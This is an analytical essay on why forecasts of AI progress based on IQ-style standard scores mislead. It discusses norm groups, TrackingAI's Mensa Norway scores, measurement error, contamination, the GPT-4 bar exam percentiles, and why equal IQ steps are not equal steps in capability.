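# Forecasting AI from its scores on human tests: why standard-score trends mislead

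## What a standard score is and how AI systems came to be given one

A standard score shows how far a test result is from the average of a group of people, measured in units of the group's spread. IQ is the best-known example. Psychologists use such scores to compare people with one another. In the last few years, researchers, journalists and AI companies have also used them for AI systems, mostly language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word (ChatGPT runs on one). New models come out every few months and usually score higher than the old ones. People can extend this trend to predict when AI will pass the average person, the top one per cent, or everybody. Whether the scores support such predictions depends a good deal on how they are calculated.

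### From raw score to standard score

A test yields a raw score, for example 62 right answers out of 80. This score means little by itself because it depends on how hard the test is. Testers therefore give the test to a sample of people, called the norm group. A score's percentile is the percentage of the norm group that scored below it. If 84 per cent of the group got fewer than 62 right, a score of 62 is at the 84th percentile.

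The standard score, usually written z, takes two other numbers from the norm group: the mean and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. With x for the raw score,

z = (x − mean) / SD

If the norm group averages 50 right answers with an SD of 12, a score of 62 gives z = (62 − 50) / 12 = +1. IQ is the same number in different clothes:

IQ = 100 + 15z

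So 62 right answers become an IQ of 115. The 100 and the 15 are conventions and add no information.

Many published exam results give only a percentile, without the mean and SD. Converting a percentile to z requires assuming that scores follow the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape in which most people cluster near the mean and numbers thin out quickly on both sides. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, then a percentile p (written as a fraction) corresponds to z = Φ⁻¹(p). The 50th percentile gives 0, the 90th gives 1.28 and the 99th gives 2.33, or IQs of 100, 119 and 135. IQ scores are almost guaranteed to follow the curve because test makers scale them to fit it. For a law-school entrance exam, the assumption is a guess, and it matters most at the top, where small differences in percentile become large differences in z. Going from the 50th percentile to the 51st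 adds less than half an IQ point, while going from the 99th to the 99.9th adds more than eleven.

The same curve tells us how rare each score is:

| Standard score | IQ | Percentile | People above this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 in 2 |
| +1 | 115 | 84.1 | about 1 in 6 |
| +2 | 130 | 97.7 | about 1 in 44 |
| +3 | 145 | 99.87 | about 1 in 740 |
| +4 | 160 | 99.997 | about 1 in 32,000 |

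Some people use the table in reverse, going from rarity to score. The essay *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* proposes counting how rare a human has to be to match a machine, then reading an "IQ-equivalent" off the bell curve. It does this with a ladder of mathematics competitions. The method doesn't use an IQ test and needs only a head count and the assumption that the bell curve holds that far from the average.

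Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay by an AI safety group on how far AI might progress once it automates its own research, illustrates these rarities with a profession of 2 million people. The median member ranks 1 millionth. A person at +1 SD ranks about 300,000th, one at +3 about 2,700th, and one at +4 about 63rd, while +5 is slightly better than the best person in the field. A score of +6 corresponds to the best person from 500 such Earths. On this curve, the highest score among the 8 billion people alive is a little above +6.3, or an IQ of about 195. The formula can give higher scores, but there are no people at those scores to compare a machine with.

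### The norm group

A standard score compares a test-taker with a norm group, so a score quoted without its group is incomplete. In an early example involving a chatbot, the Finnish assessment psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most common IQ test, and reported the result in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* (2023). ChatGPT earned a Verbal IQ of 155 on five subtests, which Roivainen described as better than 99.9 per cent of the norm group, a sample of 2,450 Americans.

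Taken literally, the 99.9th percentile is an IQ of 146. An IQ of 155 is z = +3.67, which about 1 person in 8,000 exceeds. A sample of 2,450 should contain two or three people above 146 and most likely nobody above 155, so it cannot do much to tell these scores apart. Up there the number depends on the assumed shape of the curve more than on any people whom ChatGPT beat. (ChatGPT also got the maximum on some subtests, which means it had reached their ceiling, the highest score a test can give.)

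A score's meaning depends on the comparison group, even at scores that plenty of people reach. Roivainen reports that college-educated Americans in the sample averaged a Verbal IQ of 113, and that 1 in 20 of them scored 132 or more. In the general population, roughly 1 person in 60 scores that high. A headline that places a model "in the top 2 per cent" may therefore be true of the public but not of the people whose jobs the reader has in mind.

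Norm groups also become outdated. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites James Flynn's finding that IQ test performance rose over the twentieth century by 5 to 25 points per generation. Test makers have to keep adjusting the questions or recalculating the mean and SD to hold the average at 100. If performance rises by 15 points in a generation, answers that earned an IQ of 100 against the parents' norms earn 85 against the children's. A computer program that gave the same answers both times would also drop 15 points.

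This is why a standard score gives a place among people and not an amount of ability. Height can be expressed both ways. If men in some country average 175 cm with an SD of 7 cm, a man at +2 is 189 cm tall, and he would be that tall whatever the heights of other men. IQ has no underlying unit like the centimetre. The raw score is a count of right answers on one particular test, and z is that count relative to other people's counts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* makes the related point that a rise from IQ 50 to IQ 55 might be a significant improvement for an AI system even though it looks very small on the human scale.

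### How AI systems came onto the scale

IQ is an attractive scale partly because it is familiar. The essay *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, posted on the forum LessWrong, calls it the metric of intelligence that people actually have some intuitive feeling for, and this seems right. Nearly everyone has a picture, possibly a wrong one, of someone with an IQ of 130, while few readers know what to make of 71 per cent on a programming benchmark. IQ is also a single number, which makes it easy to rank models and draw a line through them. And it seems to come with an interpretation. *On the universal definition of intelligence* sets out a reading in which an AI system that scores 130 is comparable in intelligence to a human who scores 130.

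Most of the objections are to that last step. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that general intelligence is an ability to reach many goals in many environments, and that any reduction of it to one linear quantity is arbitrary. On that view, an excellent IQ test result does not justify any assumption about what an AI system can do elsewhere. Roivainen's chatbot is a decent example. It had a Verbal IQ of 155 but could not give the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. The objection applies to reading the score as a general description of the machine. Somebody who only wanted to predict the next score on the same test could accept the objection and still do so, but in practice hardly anyone wants only that.

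The habit itself grew in stages. Mass testing of adults goes back at least to the First World War, when the US Army used intelligence tests to screen recruits, as *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts in its history of the subject. So when language models became good enough to sit tests, the tests and their norms were already lying around. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren’t people*, tells how the psychologist Taylor Webb tried abstract problems of the IQ-test kind on OpenAI's GPT-3 in early 2022 and was shocked at how many it could solve. (The rest of Heaven's title is a plea to stop testing models as if they were people.)

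The larger push came in March 2023 with OpenAI's technical report on its model GPT-4. OpenAI had given the model many exams designed for humans, including the SAT and the GRE, which American universities use for admissions, and the bar exam for lawyers. It reported where the model would have placed among human candidates. Redwood Research used the normal curve to convert the exam percentiles of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 into standard scores (z), then calculated the difference. On the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam, the gap was 1.2 SDs, the same size as a move from the 40th percentile (z = −0.25) to the 83rd (z = +0.95). The gap was 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.4 on the verbal part, and only 0.5 on the SAT.

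Redwood Research rounds this to "around 1 SD" with large error bars, which are needed because each of these SDs comes from a different norm group. LSAT takers want to become lawyers, while GRE takers want to go to graduate school. The essay then applies the result to standing within a profession, whose members are yet another group, and acknowledges that this is a messy approximation.

From 2024, public rankings also listed an IQ for each new model, so anyone could follow the rise in scores. The best known used puzzles from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society.

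The rate comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who remarked in early 2025 that AI gains roughly one standard deviation of IQ each year and called the estimate unscientific. The most likely occasion is a conversation with Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, at an event for companies in Tokyo on 3 February 2025. The remark is not in SoftBank's written account of the day (2025), which covers Altman's comments on AI agents for businesses. The best candidate for a first-hand record is therefore the nearly two-hour video in SoftBank's *Press Conference Materials* (2025).

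Taken literally, the remark implies that a model starting at the human average would still be behind 1 person in 6 after one year at Altman's rate, 1 in 44 after two years, 1 in 740 after three and 1 in 32,000 after four. Some time in the seventh year, it would pass the last person alive. But the remark, at least as people repeat it, comes with no test and no norm group, so it can't be checked as it stands.

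Redwood Research puts the gain at around 1 SD for each tenfold increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and thinks effective compute has been growing about fifteenfold a year. Together, these imply a gain of about 1.2 SDs a year, which is close to Altman's estimate. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* instead has the whole human range, from −3 to +3 SDs, spanning about two factors of ten in compute, so each tenfold increase adds three SDs. At fifteenfold growth, that would be 3.5 SDs, or more than 50 IQ points, every year. I would not rely heavily on either figure. The agreement between the first estimate and Altman's is also weak evidence, because individual exams gave anything from 0.5 to 1.4 SDs a year.

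### The terms of a forecast

In 2024, after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* put the IQ of AI at the time between 100 and 120. It quoted a projection by Maxim Lott, who runs one of the public rankings: "We should start seeing AIs breaking 140 IQ in 2026."

The frontier score is the best score that any system has reached up to a given date. Frontier scores over time form a trajectory, which can only rise or stay level because a weak new model doesn't lower the record. A lucky result therefore stays in the record too. A threshold is a score fixed in advance, and the crossing date is the date the frontier score first reaches it. Lott expected the frontier score to reach the threshold of 140 in 2026. On the human scale, 140 is z = +2.67, which about 1 person in 260 exceeds.

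At Altman's 15 points a year, a frontier AI system scoring 120 would reach 140 in 16 months, and one scoring 100 would take 32 months. The Deep Dive's range for AI's score that day is therefore wide enough to double the forecast time, even if the rate is held fixed.

The rate may also change. A jump is a rise between successive frontier scores that is much larger than the earlier trend implied, such as a 25-point gain after records that each added about 5. A single jump can bring a crossing date forward by a year or more, and it can come from a better model or from a change in how someone ran the test.

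The normal curve is used to turn percentiles into standard scores and standard scores into rarities. It describes how people differ from one another at one time. Because it contains no information about how fast successive machines move along the scale, it can't help predict their next scores from a series of earlier ones.

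## Scoring a machine on a test made for people

Many of the AI IQ scores in the press come from TrackingAI, Maxim Lott's ranking, where OpenAI's o1 scored 120 in 2024. To produce that score, Lott turned picture puzzles into text, ran the model, counted its right answers and converted the count to an IQ on a scale made for people. Some of these steps can shift the result by a few points and others by twenty or thirty.

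### From 25 right answers to an IQ of 120

Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* is a free online test with 35 picture puzzles and a 25-minute limit, or about 43 seconds per puzzle. In the sample puzzle, one box in a grid of nine is empty, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six options. The puzzles get harder as the test goes on, but each right answer earns one point. Wrong answers aren't penalized, so guessing is better than leaving a puzzle blank. The result is an IQ between 85 and 145. Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one, and Mensa International offers it on its own site "for entertainment purposes only".

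When Lott first gave chatbots the puzzles as pictures, they all failed, though ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a puzzle it had misread. So in March 2024 he described all 35 puzzles in words, hoping the descriptions were precise enough for a smart blind person to draw them. ChatGPT-4 took this version twice and averaged 13 right answers, which corresponds to an IQ of 85, the lowest score on the scale.

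Some models did worse than that, so Lott extended the scale downwards. One question was worth about 3 IQ points near the bottom, and he took off 3 points for each question short of 13. Random guessing among six options gets 35/6, or about 5.8, right answers:

85 − 3 × (13 − 5.8) ≈ 63.5

A score of 63 is therefore no better than random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4o got that score in 2025 when it worked from the pictures.

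o1 got 25 of the 35 questions right, as The Deep Dive reported, and the newsletter What's brewing in AI gave the resulting IQ as 120. Counting up from 13 right answers at 3 points each gives 121, so Lott's exchange rate seems to hold in the middle of the scale too.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a puzzle on one attempt and miss it on the next. TrackingAI therefore repeats the test, and by April 2025 it was averaging each model's seven latest runs, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The article also criticizes the ranking for being published without standard deviations or confidence intervals.

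Models also sometimes refuse to answer. CryptoSlate says TrackingAI repeats a refused prompt up to ten times and keeps the latest successful answer. But the prompt it describes has options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which suit an opinion questionnaire rather than a grid puzzle, so the IQ test may follow a different rule. If the scorer counts two refusals as wrong answers, the model can lose up to 6 points, while random guesses on the same two puzzles would have earned back 1 point on average.

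The time limit is another mismatch. A person who would have solved puzzle 33 with another minute is scored as failing it, and the human scores behind the scale include many such failures. A model reads the whole puzzle at once and has no comparable time limit.

### The error in one score

Suppose the 35 puzzles are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and the model would solve 25/35 of the pool, or 71 per cent. The number of right answers then varies from one draw to the next with a standard error of

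√(35 × 0.714 × 0.286) ≈ 2.7 questions

At 3 points a question, that is 8 IQ points. The usual 95 per cent range extends about 16 points in each direction, so a score of 120 is compatible with anything from 104 to 136. Four people in ten score above 104, and about 1 in 120 score above 136.

Repeating the test removes only part of this error. Suppose that o1 always solves 20 of the puzzles, never solves 5, and solves each of the remaining 10 half the time, so it still averages 25. Chance variation between runs then has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), about 1.6 questions or 5 IQ points. The rest of the error comes from which puzzles the test's author happened to include. Variances add, so this part is √(7.1 − 2.5), about 2.2 questions or 6.5 IQ points. Averaging seven runs cuts the first part to under 2 points but doesn't change the second, so the total falls from 8 points to 6.7,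 and even a thousand runs would only reduce it to 6.5.

The calculation is a bit pessimistic for two reasons. Mensa Norway's puzzles run from easy to hard, so they cover the range of difficulty more evenly than a random draw would. All models also face the same 35 puzzles, so a lucky selection helps many of them at once. That advantage partly cancels out in comparisons between models, but not in comparisons with people or when moving to another test.

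A model's score can also change while its name stays the same. GPT-4o had a worded score of 95 in April 2025 and 91 in June. *IQ of AI* (Dogra, 2025), which compiled a list from the Mensa Norway results, put it at 109 by December. o1 Pro, a version of o1 that spends more computation on each answer, fell from 122 to 102 between April and June. Even if all of the binomial error were luck within runs, an average of seven runs would have a standard error of only 3 points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a 20-point drop. OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name, or TrackingAI may have changed something about the test. Either way, a forecaster who copied the scores in April would have had different data from one who copied them in June.

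### Scores above the top of the scale

The Mensa Norway test gives no score above 145, but two articles report higher scores without mentioning this limit. Dogra lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147, and in spring 2026 CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* put OpenAI's next model at 150.

TrackingAI probably extends the scale upwards the way Lott had extended it downwards. At 3 points a question, 33 right answers give 145, 34 give 148 and all 35 give 151. An average over several runs can fall between these scores. This is a guess from the arithmetic, since neither article explains how TrackingAI converts the top scores.

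Other reports of the same ranking do stop at 145. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) lists xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision), the version that works from the pictures, as tied for first with that score. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) repeats the 145 but leaves out the word "Vision". The 150 may therefore come from the test in words and the 145 from the one in pictures, though that would not quite explain why Voronoi calls 145 the highest score in its ranking. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, gives the range of TrackingAI's Mensa scores as 85 to 145 but still extends their trend to about 170.

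On this reading, one more right answer raises a score from 147 to 150. On the bell curve, about 1 person in 1,150 scores at least 147 and about 1 in 2,300 scores at least 150, although the test's makers don't distinguish between the two scores.

The binomial formula isn't much help here either, because it gives a perfect paper an error of zero, which is absurd. It is more sensible to work out how weak a model could be and still have a reasonable chance of getting everything right. A model that solves 92 per cent of such puzzles would get all 35 right about one time in twenty. On average it would get 32 right, for an IQ of about 142. A single perfect paper is therefore consistent with any ability from about 142 upwards, and the test has no harder questions to narrow the range.

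### Pictures, words and secret questions

TrackingAI also gives models a private test, which it keeps offline so that the questions do not end up in training data. The table shows scores on this test and on both versions of the public test. The April figures come from CryptoSlate, the December public scores from Dogra, and the December private scores from Parsers VC's *Next-Gen AI*.

| Model | Date | Public test, worded | Public test, pictured | Private test |
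|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 95 | – | 64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 106 | – | 97 |
| o1 Pro | April 2025 | 122 | 86 | 107 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 136 | – | 116 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 141 | 111 | 127 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | December 2025 | 141 | 123 | 127 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 147 | 135 | – |

o1 Pro scored 36 points lower with pictures than with verbal descriptions, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 12 points lower. One reason for such losses is that models misread shapes, which is why Lott used words. But a description also does part of the puzzle for the model. Whoever writes "a black circle in the top left corner, with a line through it" has already decided that the circle and the line are separate objects, and that colour and position might matter. A person looking at the grid has to decide this for themselves. The worded score therefore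 compares a model that read descriptions with norms from people who looked at pictures.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on the version of the test. Between June and December 2025, the best score rose 14 points on the worded version, from 133 to 147, and 38 points on the pictured version, from 97 to 135.

All six models in the table with a private score did worse on the private test than on the public one, by 9 to 31 points. One possible reason is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* explains that the private test exists because the Mensa Norway puzzles have been on the internet for years and a model may have trained on them. Jaš suggests that contamination may also explain why older models still do fairly well on the public test, while most of the top performers on the private one were very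 recent releases.

The private test may be harder than the Mensa test. SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ*, a repost of the TechRadar article, says the private test was designed to match the Mensa test in difficulty, but that is weaker evidence than comparing the scores of a few hundred people who took both. If the private test were harder by a fixed amount, every model should lose about the same number of points, give or take the error in the scores. The four April gaps are 31, 9, 15 and 20 points. They average 19 with a standard deviation of 9, and errors of 8 points in each score would produce about that much spread by themselves. The differences between models therefore don't tell us much about which of them saw the answers.

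o1 Pro provides a further clue because CryptoSlate gives its pictured score on the private test too, which was 97. With words, it did 15 points better on the public test. With pictures, it did 11 points better on the private one. A private test that was simply harder should have been harder in both versions. The pattern fits better if the public test's wording helps the model in some way, either because descriptions of the puzzles leaked into the training data or because the descriptions give away more of the solution. This is one model, though, and a gap of 11 points is well within the error.

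A model can also rely on practice, which falls between memorising and reasoning afresh. After training on thousands of grid puzzles from elsewhere, it may know the usual tricks (shapes rotate, colours alternate, the third box combines the first two) without having seen any of these 35. A person who had practised that much would also beat the norms. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, as TrackingAI's researchers acknowledge, according to CryptoSlate. Nor do the questions stay fully secret, because each run sends them to the servers of the company whose model is being tested.

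Contamination of the public test is a poor explanation for the whole rise in scores, because scores on the private test rose too. Between April and December 2025, the private score went from 116 for o3 to 127 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a gain of 11 points, while the public score rose only 5 points between the same two models. The progress looks real, but the level reached is uncertain by roughly 15 or 20 points. At Altman's 15 points a year, that changes the date when a model crosses a threshold by at least a year.

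### Which people count as the norm

The bar exam shows how much the comparison group can matter even when nobody disputes the raw score. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. Eric Martínez checked the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) and found that the figure appeared to come from a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates failed in July, and the February group scores well below other candidates.

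Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups. Converting his percentiles with the bell curve gives the following:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile | Standard score | As an IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | +1.28 | 119 |
| July candidates | below 69 | below +0.50 | below 107 |
| First-time candidates | about 62 | +0.31 | 105 |
| Candidates who passed | about 48 | −0.05 | 99 |

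GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but changing the group of people it is compared with moves the result by 1.3 standard deviations, or 16 months of progress at Altman's rate. On the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work, GPT-4 fell to about the 15th percentile of those who passed, which would be an IQ of 84. None of the rows is exactly wrong, but the headline used the one most favorable to the model.

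Law exams have thousands of candidates, but human baselines for AI benchmarks often come from far fewer people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small samples of easy-to-recruit people, different sets of questions for people and models, and results reported without any statement of uncertainty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues put the average for experts in the relevant field at about 70 per cent, but a figure of 81 per cent is also in use. A model that scores 75 per cent is therefore above or below the human expert average depending on which figure is used. Skilled people from outside the field get about 22 per cent, slightly below what they would be expected to score by guessing among four options.

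Romero and colleagues propose to make the whole world population the norm group. Since nobody is going to test a random sample of humanity on every benchmark, they ask language models to estimate the result. They start with questions that real people have answered, taken from school surveys such as PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, and other sources. A language model then receives the question, the share of the sample that got it right, a description of the sample and a description of humanity (its ages, schooling, languages, health and so on). From these it estimates p, the share of all people who would succeed. The difficulty level of the question is

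L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a question that 1 person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that 1 person in 100 can answer is at level 2. An AI system that copes with level 2 in some ability can then do what 1 person in 100 can, whichever benchmark the questions came from.

The idea depends on the estimates, and Romero and colleagues tested these where they could. They gave the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. The adjustment helped on ICAR, where the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 for the subgroup's own rate. Errors were larger on TIMSS, which covers dozens of countries, at 12 to 16 points. The estimates there correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for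 the unadjusted subgroup rates, so the language models' adjustments lost information about which questions people find hard.

A world norm has to cover varied populations. Both checks cover only people who took the test, and no comparable check exists for the billions who never took anything like it. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that errors grow with cultural distance. Their proposal improves on using a convenience sample of graduate students as the baseline, because they specify the intended norm group and measure some of the error, but it can't yet support a claim about 1 person in 1,000.

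### What a score predicts about other abilities

People care about someone's IQ because it helps predict abilities that the test did not cover. Clearer Thinking's *Beyond simple intelligence tests* found that people who did well on one intelligence task tended to do well on nearly every other, as psychologists have found for more than a century. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with one hidden quantity, called the general factor or g. It is a weighted average of the tasks and accounts for a large part of the differences between people.

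If two tests correlate at r in some population, the best straight-line prediction for a member of that population is

expected z on test B = r × z on test A

With r = 0.5, people with an IQ of 150 on one test (z = +3.33) should average an IQ of 125 on the other (z = +1.67), with a standard deviation of 13 points around that average. Because the value of r comes from people, using it for a language model assumes that the model's abilities are related to each other the way a person's are.

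*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) gave an early reason to doubt machines' scores on human tests. It described a program of fewer than a thousand lines that scored around the human average on several IQ tests. The program had routines only for common question types, such as continuing a number series. People with average scores can usually also hold a conversation or follow a recipe, but the program could do neither, because it was written for the tests.

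A language model is very different from that program, and models that score well on one test do tend to score well on others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that scores on all the tests were positively correlated, with a strong general factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, relies on the same pattern. However, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to describe the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. They labelled these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

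Part of the general factor may come from which models are in the sample. If every child in a school takes a spelling test, the scores will correlate with shoe size because older children tend to spell better and have bigger feet. Language models likewise vary widely in size and age, and the bigger, newer ones are better at almost everything. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored higher on the general factor. This kind of correlation is still useful for predicting how the next large model will do on a familiar benchmark. It is less useful for choosing between two large models of the same age, just as shoe size won't identify the best speller in a class.

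In the essay "There is no IQ for AI", Gabriel Alfour rejects the analogy with people altogether. One argument for that view is that companies can choose which abilities to train. Human brains share a common design, and no one can rebuild theirs to do better at one kind of puzzle. But a company can train its next model on a great deal of programming data to make it better at programming, without necessarily improving its grasp of physical space. How far abilities improve together then depends partly on what companies choose to train, which can change from year to year. Romero and colleagues, however, point to evidence that people and language models tend to fail on the same questions, provided that researchers have a good measure of difficulty. For example, both struggle with longer additions and harder anagrams. So a human scale may apply to models within a narrow kind of task even if it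 doesn't apply across different kinds.

The strongest evidence against carrying the meaning of a test score over from people to machines comes from fitting both in one statistical model. A fit from August 2026 does this with AI systems and nine groups of people, from the average human to committees of experts. It gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks on a computer, and the question-answering of older benchmarks. It predicted scores that had been left out of the fit far better than a version with a single ability.

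Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. In the four-ability fit, the best models are ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge, but on abstract puzzles they are ahead of the average person and behind the experts. Because the order differs between the two abilities, a single scale can't rank models and people correctly on both.

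The fit is based on little data, since only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The calculation did not settle on a solution without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four in ten runs reached a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. Some months earlier, TrackingAI had placed the best model above all but 1 person in 2,300 on Mensa Norway's grids, which are also abstract puzzles. The two results can't both be a fair summary of AI's ability on abstract puzzles, and the worded descriptions are one obvious possible explanation for the difference.

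Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because it hides how uneven a model's abilities are. AI IQ, a site created by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, sorts 12 benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, turns each score into an IQ and takes the mean of the four groups. A model with 150 in two groups and 100 in the others gets 125, the same as a model with 125 in all four. In May 2026 the site gave GPT-5.4 an IQ of about 131. According to VentureBeat, the conversion uses "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", so the IQs depend on somebody's judgement instead of a norm group. VentureBeat also quotes a critic who calls AI "far too jagged" for such a number.

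Some of the jaggedness comes from how benchmark makers pick their questions. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions, tried each candidate question on leading AI models and threw it out if a model got it right (University of Sydney, 2026), which guaranteed low early scores. The makers of ARC-AGI looked for puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard, so the early human lead was by design. Makers of IQ tests also filter their questions, but they keep the ones that separate people from one another, without considering how hard a machine would find them.

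## Why equal steps in standard score are not equal steps in capability

Even if no answers had leaked, the questions were hard enough, and the model's rank among people was beyond dispute, a forecaster would still have to decide whether a rise from IQ 100 to 115 is as much progress as a rise from 130 to 145. Both rises are 15 points because of how psychologists build the scale, which is little evidence that the model's capability grew by the same amount each time.

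### Where the spacing of IQ points comes from

Statisticians sort scales by the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race, for example, show that the second runner beat the third, but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same as the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice 10 kilograms. Claiming that AI improved as much this year as last year requires at least an interval scale, and claiming that it became twice as capable requires a ratio scale.

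IQ's apparently equal intervals usually come from an assumed bell curve. Test makers rank the norm group by number of right answers, then give each rank the z-score it would have on that curve. This conversion uses only the order of the people. Three people at the 50th, 84th and 97.7th percentiles get IQs of 100, 115 and 130, whether the third solved two more puzzles than the second or twenty more. Squaring everyone's raw score would leave every IQ unchanged. If test makers used a skewed curve with a long upper tail instead, the same ranking would produce larger gaps between scores at the top.

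The plain formula for z keeps the spacing of the raw scores instead of ranking them. This doesn't help much, because raw scores count right answers, and the test's author decides how many questions of each difficulty to include. Adding ten hard questions would spread out the people at the top relative to everybody else.

Psychologists nevertheless average IQs, put them into regressions and get sensible results. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that this works because the methods tolerate a fair amount of stretching in the scale, and because the conclusions are often about order, such as that one group tends to score higher than another. Trend lines are more sensitive to stretching because their slope depends on the spacing between scores.

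The table follows an imaginary machine that gains 15 IQ points a year. Each column describes the same progress.

| Year | IQ | Percentile | People above this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 15.9 | 5 in 6 |
| 1 | 100 | 50.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 115 | 84.1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 130 | 97.7 | about 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 145 | 99.87 | about 1 in 740 |

The scores in the IQ column rise in a straight line. In percentiles, the machine gains 34 points in the second year and only 2 in the fourth, so progress seems to have stalled. In the last column, its score becomes about 3 times as rare in the second year and 17 times as rare in the fourth, so progress seems to be accelerating sharply. All three columns contain the same ranks, and we can't tell from the ranks which column is proportional to ability.

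### How far apart people are

Some abilities do have a natural unit, such as the number of pages a translator gets through in a day. Say a machine's output doubles every T months, and people who are one SD apart always differ by a factor f. The machine then gains one SD in

T × log₂(f) months

Suppose a machine's capability doubles every 7 months, and one standard deviation among people corresponds to a factor of f in capability. The machine then gains one standard deviation in 7 months if f = 2, 2.6 months if f = 1.3, and 23 months if f = 10. It improves at the same pace in all three cases, and only the spread among people differs. A forecaster who switches from the general public to a single profession, where people probably differ less, will therefore see the machine's standard score rise faster.

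The size of f varies widely between activities. Lewis notes that someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. By contrast, METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that its own engineers did some programming tasks about ten times as fast as the people it used as a human baseline, though the engineers had a head start because the tasks came from METR's own code. In football, the size of the gap depends on what is measured. Lewis observes that the greatest players are only slightly ahead of ordinary professionals in speed or in how hard they kick, but far ahead in titles and earnings.

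Chess is the best-measured case because players have ratings based on thousands of games. Under the Elo system, the expected result for player A against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A 100-point Elo lead gives a player a 64 per cent chance of winning, ignoring draws, anywhere on the scale. Every additional 120 points double the odds of winning. Elo is therefore an interval scale for beating opponents, and the odds form a ratio scale.

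In 1967 Mac Hack VI, a program from MIT, played in amateur tournaments at a rating of roughly 1,400. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800. That is a gain of about 47 points a year. If tournament players' ratings have an SD of 300, which is only a guess, machines took an average of more than six years to gain one SD. We can't calculate this for the whole population, because most people have no rating.

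At Sam Altman's rate of one standard deviation a year, a machine would have gone from decent amateur to world champion at chess in under five years. Computer chess shows that this step can take a generation, even though both levels are within the human range. This doesn't refute Altman, who was talking about a different ability in a different decade.

### Where the human scale ends

The human scale ends near +6.3 SDs, the level expected of the highest scorer among the 8 billion people alive, so the limit depends on the size of the population. If the population doubled and the distribution of ability stayed the same, the limit would rise by about 1.6 IQ points. Finding one person at +7 SDs would take the population of about a hundred Earths.

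A machine slightly better than every human and a machine a thousand times better both rank first, so comparing them with humans can't tell them apart. In practice, comparisons with the norm group used for ChatGPT's Verbal IQ reach this limit much earlier, at a standard score of about +3.4.

Chess ratings continue past the best human because engines can play one another. But Lewis notes that top engines would mostly draw if they began from the normal starting position, so organizers make them start from lopsided ones. It is debatable whether games from these positions still measure the same skill.

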